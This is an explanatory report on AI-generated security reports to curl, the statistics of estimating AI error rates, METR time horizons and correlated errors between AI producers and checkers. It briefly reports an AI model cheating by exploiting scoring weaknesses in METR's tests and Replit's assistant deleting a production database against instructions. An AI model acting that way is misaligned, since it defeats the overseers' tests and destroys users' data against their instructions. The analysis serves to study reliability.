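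A real bug may not be exploitable in practice. One report to curl concerned wildcard certificates, which cover every site whose name has a given ending. Because of a bug, curl accepted such a certificate for a host name that began with a dot, like ".example.com". The internet's naming system doesn't allow these names. An attacker would have to make the victim's computer find an address for one, which mostly requires local access, and run an impostor site with a matching certificate. The curl team fixed the bug but decided that in practice nobody was at risk.

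That made it an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. The reporter disagreed and took the case to MITRE, which oversees the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Stenberg explained the decision three times between February and June 2026 before MITRE accepted it. He argues that a needless entry creates work for security teams around the world, who respond by updating their software. The documentation often settles such questions, since behaviour that it describes or warns against is usually not a vulnerability. But even experts can change their minds. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then reclassified it as just a bug (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*).

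The team also has to find out whether it already knows about the fault. Different people now run similar AI tools on the same code and find the same things. In a comment that Willison quoted in April 2026, Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said duplicates had begun to arrive every day, which had never happened before. Comparing the faulty code is a better way to spot duplicates than comparing the wording of the reports. Triagers can check for duplicates early, because finding one spares them most of the other steps.

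A bug's severity depends on what an attacker could achieve and how many conditions the attack requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. After an interrupted upload, curl could keep using memory it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and make curl run the attacker's code. But the victim would have to upload a file of roughly the right size to that server, and the attacker would have to predict how the victim's system arranges its memory. A crash was more likely. The curl team therefore rated the flaw HIGH, the second-highest of its four levels, and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

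The last question is whether there is a fix that works. A proposed patch should stop the reproducer from triggering the fault without breaking anything else, and the reproducer can then become a permanent test. The team can't apply a patch that comes with the report without checking it. In a batch of findings that curl received in November 2026, one described a fault backwards, and applying its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

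### From slop to too many good reports

Most reports to curl were wrong even before AI slop became common. The project began paying for reports in 2019 and had received 520 by spring 2025, according to a tally that Stenberg posted. The team had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed 104 (20%) as ordinary bugs. It had marked only 11 (2%) as AI slop, and the remaining 63% were invalid for other reasons.

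Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, reports that this had changed by the first half of 2025, when about 20% of submissions were AI slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. With one genuine vulnerability in every twenty reports, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each one it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. In one week that December, curl received twelve submissions through the reporting platform HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*.

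curl's rewards for bug reports ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, which made even reports that would probably be rejected worth sending. A report with a 1 in 25 chance of earning the lowest amount was worth $20 on average, and an AI system could write it in minutes. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but moved back in March because GitHub didn't suit its needs.

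In April, after the return to HackerOne, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of slop. Reports were arriving every 20 hours, about twice as often as in 2025, and almost all involved AI.

The end of the bounty probably doesn't explain much of this improvement. In mid-February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that there were fewer reports but slop had already reached the new inbox. Asked in April what curl had done to improve the quality, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer overlooks the bounty and the two moves, but other projects also saw reports improve. Tarreau said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier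 to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects confirmed the trend.

The improvement lasted. The slop rate was still low according to the October slides, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called the reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". For comparison, maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey that month guessed that a quarter of incoming pull requests were slop. There were still exceptions. In August, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, curl banned a reporter whose AI seemed to have grossly misled him.

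Reports may be called "accurate" even if most do not describe vulnerabilities. Over most of 2026, about 43% of reports to curl described ordinary bugs. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near its April level of 15%, about four in ten reports identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

Good reports also take longer to process than bad ones, because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days. In May 2026, with more than one report arriving each day, he was spending almost all his working time on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while, and no emergency arose that month. But by early September, the team had a long queue again.

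### What AI scans found in curl

In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws for a public release. In May, someone with access scanned curl's code with it and sent the results to Stenberg. The results included five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, pointing to shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The results also included about twenty other bugs, hardly any of which were false positives.

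The rate of one in five comes from a sample of only five, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. Curl was also an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but that AI tools in general find far more flaws than older analysers do.

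A scan that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the code has no bugs. Mythos reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities in May, but the flaw that OSS Scanner found in September was one. Mythos must have missed it unless the flaw was introduced after May.

OSS Scanner's own results were mixed. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an automated email that the service sent in November with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The curl team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all rated LOW. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was the finding that described the fault the wrong way round.

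OSS Scanner's precision, the share of its findings that are true, was 91% if any real problem counts, but 11% if the finding has to be a vulnerability, as the email claimed. The second figure is low partly because the curl team had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a LOW vulnerability, so the same scan would have scored somewhat higher on that measure a year earlier.

The security company AISLE reports better results. It says that curl accepted as valid 28 of the 29 findings AISLE submitted in August (AISLE, 2026). AISLE's staff check the AI's findings before submitting them, and Stenberg, quoted in the press release, credits this "team of skilled humans" as well as the findings. The tools were much less precise a year earlier. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reported that curl had worked through 809 potential issues from AISLE and another tool, ZeroPath,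 and that about 15% were real problems.

| Findings | Number | Real problems | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 28 (97%) | at least 6 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

The Mythos row leaves out its list of ordinary bugs, which would raise the share of real problems considerably.

Few of the vulnerabilities that AI finds lead to attacks. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that, for the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, had produced more than 23,000 findings and 126 published vulnerabilities.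 The other findings may also have been real, since ordinary bugs never enter the public catalogue and some vulnerabilities may have been waiting for a fix.

### Why accurate scanners raise so many false alarms

Even an accurate scanner can have low precision if flaws are rare. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions and that 20 of them contain a real flaw. A scanner detects 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions:

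True findings: 0.80 × 20 = 16

False findings: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

Precision: 16 / (16 + 100) ≈ 14%

The scanner is right about 99% of the sound functions, yet six out of seven alarms are false. There are 499 sound functions for every flawed one, so a 1% error rate on the sound ones produces more false alarms than there are real flaws. The proportion of flawed functions is called the base rate, and working out a scanner's precision requires at least a rough idea of it.

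Now suppose that every finding must come with a reproducer that works, and that 95% of the true findings and 2% of the false ones pass this test:

True findings that pass: 0.95 × 16 = 15.2

False findings that pass: 0.02 × 100 = 2

Precision: 15.2 / (15.2 + 2) ≈ 88%

The maintainers now read about 17 reports instead of 116 and miss less than one real flaw on average. The two false findings that pass might be crashes that the reproducer itself causes, or documented behaviour.

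Precision falls again as the code improves. If the maintainers fix 16 of the 20 flaws, another scanner with the same rates would find about three of the four that are left and raise another 100 false alarms, for a precision of 3%. Even with the reproduction test, precision would reach only about 60%. A scanner's advertised precision therefore doesn't carry over from one project to the next, and a scanner that did well on neglected code may do poorly on a project like curl.

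False alarms are costly because triaging findings costs much more than scanning for them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

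Whoever runs the scan can do this sorting before contacting the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the findings reached a maintainer as a report. That percentage measures how much sorting the raw output needed. The precision of the 99 reports depends on how many the maintainers accepted.

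### Comparing the remedies

Projects can discourage bad reports, demand more from each reporter or sort the reports automatically. Curl first tried to discourage them. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It also banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee, but he thought it was hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

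Ending payment is easy and removes the reason to send reports at random, but it also removes a reason for skilled researchers to spend weeks on a project. By July 2025, curl had paid just over $90,000 in bounties for 81 vulnerabilities, about $1,100 each, which is cheap for professional work, excluding the time spent on triage. Ending payment also can't stop reports from people who sincerely believe what their AI tells them. Since curl's reports improved at the same time as everyone else's, its experience is weak evidence that ending payment works.

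Requiring a reproducer addresses the problem more directly because it tests the claim rather than the reporter's motives. It would have exposed the invented HTTP/3 crash. It also shifts the work to the reporter and gives maintainers something they can reuse as a test. Reproducers used to be hard to write, which also limited the number of reports, but Stenberg says writing one now takes "just a prompt or two". The requirement therefore still filters out false reports but no longer limits the number of true ones. It also doesn't separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. The OSS Scanner findings came with reproducers, but 36 of the 45 were ordinary bugs.

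Requiring bug reporters to include a fix leaves less work after triage. Stenberg asks for a patch because even an imperfect one helps the team understand the problem. In February 2026 he said that AI-written patches were never good. By November, some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but most of its findings still needed human work. A strict rule would also turn away people who can find a vulnerability but can't fix it, and a project shouldn't refuse a report of a real vulnerability because it lacks a patch. It makes more sense to require fixes for ordinary bugs and only request them for vulnerabilities.

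Fixes appear to be catching up in at least one part of the Linux kernel, BPF, which runs small programs for tasks such as filtering network traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in November 2026 Torvalds, who created Linux, said BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, had told him that AI was now producing more fixes than bug reports there. Torvalds thinks that most other areas haven't reached that point but that this may be starting to change. The kernel has far more maintainers than most projects, so smaller projects may have to wait longer.

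Browser makers have also fixed many flaws. Tom's Hardware reports 423 security bugs fixed in a Firefox release in April and 1,072 in Chrome in June. Stenberg's slides list 271 for Firefox and 127 for Chrome in spring, with Chrome up from 30. The sources probably cover different releases or use different definitions. The fixes are good evidence that many reported flaws were real, since developers don't usually change code without a reason. The counts don't show how many reports were wrong, because false reports don't lead to fixes, and they may include flaws found without AI.

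Filtering with AI is the only one of these remedies that saves maintainers time without asking more of reporters. Suppose a filter in the example above passes 90% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones. Precision would rise from 14% to 42%, which is useful but much less than the reproduction test achieves, and the filter would discard one or two real flaws without anyone noticing. It will do worse if it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the reports. An AI filter is therefore better for deciding which reports people read first than for rejecting any. It can also flag possible duplicates, which a person can quickly confirm.

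For a project with few people, I would put the reproducer first, because it removes the most false reports for the least work.

Maintainers still have to make the harder judgement of whether a bug is a vulnerability. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws they consider LOW or MEDIUM severity on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them and check the fixes. Attackers can read public reports too, so curl still handles HIGH and CRITICAL flaws in private.

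## Measuring how often a system is wrong

The curl project investigates every report it receives, so it can count how many were wrong. A company that merges 20,000 AI-written code changes a month can't examine each one closely, so it has to estimate its error rate from a sample. Measuring rare errors takes far larger samples than most people expect.

### From checked outputs to an error rate

Before anyone reviews a change, the company has to decide what counts as a failure. "A change with a bug" is too vague, because one grader will count a misspelt message and another only a crash. A usable definition might count any change that gives some user a wrong result, loses data or opens a security hole. The definition can affect the result more than the system does. OSS Scanner was right 91% of the time when any real problem counted, but 11% of the time when only vulnerabilities counted.

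The company should then have a computer pick, say, 400 of the past month's changes at random. Picking the changes that customers complained about would overstate the error rate, and picking demonstration tasks would probably understate it. The company can sample more of the riskier changes, as long as it calculates an error rate for each risk group and weights the groups by their share of real use. Spreading the sample over many projects also helps, since a system tends to repeat its mistakes within one project.

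The graders shouldn't know who or what wrote each change, as was the case for First Proof's referees and the maintainers in METR's study. Even careful graders can distort a low error rate. Suppose 1% of the changes are faulty, and the graders catch all of those but wrongly fail 2% of the sound ones. They will report an error rate of about 3%, three times the true rate. Getting a second opinion on every reported failure removes most of this error, and rechecking some of the passes helps estimate how many faulty changes the graders missed.

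If the graders find 12 failures in the 400 changes, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%. The company is therefore probably merging between 300 and 1,000 faulty changes a month. The interval accounts only for random variation in which changes were sampled. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that decisions about deploying AI agents also vary with the mix of easy and hard tasks and the choice of judge, and a larger sample doesn't correct for either.

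### The rule of three

Suppose instead that the graders find no failures at all. The error rate could still be well above zero. If each output fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n outputs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

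p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the error rate were above 3/n, n outputs with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 400 outputs with no errors, the bound is 0.75%.

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
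|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 outputs | 300 outputs |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 outputs | 3,000 outputs |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years of continuous running for one copy of a system, or 342 years for a thousand copies. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is of the same order as the last row.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 trials. If the developers repair the fault, the count strictly has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program. A good system can also fail a test that allows no failures through bad luck. A system that fails once in 10,000 outputs has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so it would fail the test about a quarter of the time even though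 its failure rate is a tenth of the limit. A test that allows a few failures rejects good systems less often but needs more trials.

### Why testing can't show very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for software that people's lives depend on. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers of expensive fault-tolerant systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

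Repairing each fault and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% to less than 0.1% of inputs. On that trend, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs had been removed. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

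Their calculation gives much shorter test times for slow systems. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so even a short mission gives it hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. If a system takes one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many uses of AI are slow in this sense, such as a yearly decision on a benefit claim. But someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which takes much longer than a tenth of a second for a benefit decision.

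Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, and argued that adding it to the test results helps but doesn't close the gap. One of their arguments starts from an observer with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate, who considers every rate equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive another s hours is

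t / (t + s)

If a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, we can therefore claim only a 50% chance that it will run for another thousand without failing. Littlewood says in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

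Later Bayesian work found a way to get more out of the same tests. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proposed in 2013 to start from the probability that a program contains no faults at all. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90% sure of this. The program then survives n trials. If it is faultless, it will survive the next n as well. If it is faulty, let x be the chance that it survives n trials. The probability that it survives the next n, given that it survived the first, is

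(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is at least 97% for any x, because a bad program would almost certainly have failed already and a nearly perfect one will probably keep working. The odds have risen from even to at least 37 to 1. All of the improvement comes from the 90% figure, though, and the assessor has to justify that figure with something other than the tests. A machine-checked proof might justify it for a small program, but nobody could justify it for a language model that writes free text, because such models are known to make mistakes.

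### What an average hides

Most AI systems have an error rate somewhere between one in ten and one in a few thousand, and the practical question is how to handle those errors. A sample can establish a rate in that range, but a user who knows only the average can still be badly surprised.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most failures of AI agents do little harm, but a few are catastrophic. If one code change in 1,000 wipes out a customer's data, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of including no such change, and the graders will then see nothing worse than minor bugs. Severe failures therefore need a separate count and a separate upper bound on their rate. If a sample of 400 changes contains no severe failures, that bound is still 0.75%.

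Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of the overall reliability score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would get a good average. They cite the software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Their main proposal is to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents that each succeed half the time can be very different to work with. One may solve the same half of the tasks on every run, so its users soon learn which tasks to give it. The other may solve every task on half of its runs, which makes each attempt a coin toss. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate the share p of successful runs. They then average this score over all tasks:

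(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 for a task that the agent always or never solves and 0 for one that it solves half the time. An agent that solves every task half the time should score about 0, but a small number of runs raises its score because the runs rarely split exactly in half. With five runs per task, it would score 0.2 on average.

Real agents fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Where results are mixed, one successful demonstration is poor evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

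Rabanser and colleagues also measure how well agents cope with changed conditions. They reword the instructions, reorder the fields in a data file or make a tool fail, and divide the new success rate by the original one. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" will do worse with real customers than in a test with fixed wording. Across 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. The study predates the models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have changed.

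A system's overall success rate can also change when the mix of work changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on coding agents inside the company, estimates that they succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for running finished models. At these rates, the agents would succeed 68% of the time if four-fifths of a team's tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing such code, but 36% of the time if the proportions were reversed.

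Published records can mislead even if every one of them is true. Suppose ten companies each test a system on 100 cases, and all ten systems have an error rate of 1%. Each company has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, so three or four of them could probably announce a perfect score. If the others keep quiet, readers will think such systems don't fail. The best protection is to announce the test before running it and publish the result either way.

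Evidence also becomes outdated when the developer updates the model. Someone who checks 100 outputs a day needs a month to support a claim of one error in 1,000 and 300 days for one in 10,000, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model. For yes-or-no decisions, the user can update the evidence with less checking by running the new model on several thousand past cases whose right answers are known and examining only those where its decision differs from the old model's. This doesn't work so well for proofs or programs, because two correct ones rarely look alike. It also fails if the old cases were in the new model's training data.

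### Calibration and abstention

An error rate of 12% would be less of a problem if the system could flag its doubtful outputs. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To test this, graders group the checked outputs by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct outputs, and average the differences.

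Calibration alone isn't enough. A system that is right 88% of the time and always states a confidence of 88% is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The system also needs to discriminate, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Consider a second system that is also right on 880 of 1,000 outputs:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct |
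|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 |

If the second system passes the 200 doubtful cases to a person instead of answering them, its error rate falls from 12% on all cases to 5% on the ones it still answers. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. The first system scores 0.106 and the second 0.086.

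The tolerable error rate and the confidence a system should have before anyone acts on its answer both depend on the stakes. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the tolerable error rate is 10%, so the system should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%. Most benchmarks encourage guessing instead, since they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Deducting nine points for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

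An error rate after abstention means little without the share of cases the system answered, because a system that abstains from everything is never wrong. First Proof's systems labelled some of their solutions as partial, which was honest but left the problems unsolved.

The rule of three also applies to a system's stated confidence. To confirm that answers given with 99.9% confidence are right that often, someone has to check about 3,000 of them without finding an error. A calibration test on a few hundred outputs can show that answers given with 80% confidence are right roughly 80% of the time, but it can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%, and high-stakes users care most about that end of the scale. A system that is well calibrated on familiar cases may also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, so its calibration needs testing again when the work changes.

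### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times the people, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can manage. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

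For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The large difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on the model. The simplest explanation would be a constant failure rate, with the agent equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If λ is the failure rate per hour, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

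e^(−λt)

The success probability e^(−λt) equals 50% when t = 0.693/λ and 80% when t = 0.223/λ, so the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, whatever λ is. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes. METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is 19% of 16 hours, and a smaller share if the true 50% horizon is longer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which is 25% of 16 hours and also below the predicted 32%.

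Assuming a constant failure rate therefore overstates the model's reliability on shorter tasks. The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as illustrated by GPT-5, which was certain to succeed on some tasks and certain to fail on others. An agent that can complete long tasks still fails some much shorter ones, so shortening a task reduces the risk less than the formula predicts.

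It is tempting to use the same formula for the success rates that high-stakes work requires. At 99.9%, it gives

16 hours × 0.001 / 0.693 ≈ 83 seconds

On this calculation, a model that completes half of its two-day tasks would reach 99.9% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half. This figure illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks, but it isn't a measurement, and the formula was already too optimistic at 80%. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the 50% horizon of 16 hours and the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, reaches 99.9% at about 16 seconds. There isn't enough data to tell which estimate is closer. METR doesn't publish even a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on any faulty ones. In a set of 228 tasks, a single task that nobody can solve adds 0.4 percentage points to the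 failure rate, four times the 0.1% allowed at 99.9% reliability.

Even the 50% figures are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. It quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One cause is that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. Another is that the human times for long tasks are mostly estimates. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

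Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is another reason not to extend a curve from hours down to seconds.

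The largest uncertainty came from how failure was defined. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. Someone who needs the work done should treat cheating as failure, since a program that passes its tests by cheating is of no use. But the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly, so the lower figure may understate its ability. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has several people review them. Any cheating they miss still raises the score.

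METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly on tasks that a computer can score. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

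Records of real work give much shorter horizons than the hours METR found in its tests. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the difference arises because METR timed people who were new to each task. They could take up to ten times as long as someone who knew the project, so the same job counts as a longer task in METR's tests.

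The constant-failure formula is too optimistic for this work as well. Given a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of 35 to 70 minutes, at least twice Naam's figure. A company that wants to know how long a task it can safely hand over should therefore measure success rates on its own short tasks, rather than calculate them from a headline figure for long ones.

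## Using people and other AI systems as checkers

A system with too high an error rate for a task may still be usable if somebody checks its work. Suppose it errs in 5% of its outputs and a checker misses 10% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any error, the share of outputs that are wrong and still pass is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

Now suppose that half the errors are of a kind the checker always misses, perhaps because it misreads the task in the same way as the producer. It still misses 10% of the rest, so the share becomes

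0.025 + 0.025 × 0.10 = 2.75%

Correlated errors are errors that a producer and its checker tend to make on the same cases. Here they let through more than five times as many wrong outputs as independent errors would. Adding a copy of the same checker would help very little. Even if the copy's misses on the visible errors were independent, the share would fall to 2.53%, and no number of copies could bring it below 2.5%.

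If the test contained only kinds of errors the checker can detect, its developer could truthfully advertise a 10% miss rate in both cases, even though the checker misses 55% of this producer's errors in the second case. A checker's miss rate therefore has to be measured on errors made by the system it will check.

Checkers also flag correct outputs. If this checker flags 4% of the correct ones, its false alarms make up 3.8% of all outputs, while the real errors it catches in the second case make up only 2.25%. Someone who rewrote every flagged output without first checking the objection could therefore break more outputs than they fixed.

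### Programs that fail together

Engineers tried to exploit independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

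The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Students who worked separately made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

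The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work.

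Failures can coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails in 0.5% of all cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.005² = 0.0025% of cases. Instead, both fail in 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25% of cases, a hundred times as many.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They varied the model, the agent software and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Failures coincided in 429 cases out of a million, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ if the points form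 an obtuse triangle.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Over half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor version, which the other two members of a group could outvote. The groups that failed at all did so in about 416 cases on average, and none failed in more than 419. This suggests that voting prevents failures caused by one bad program but almost none of those caused by a shared mistake.

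### Correlated errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, though some agreement above that is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors affect AI grading because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

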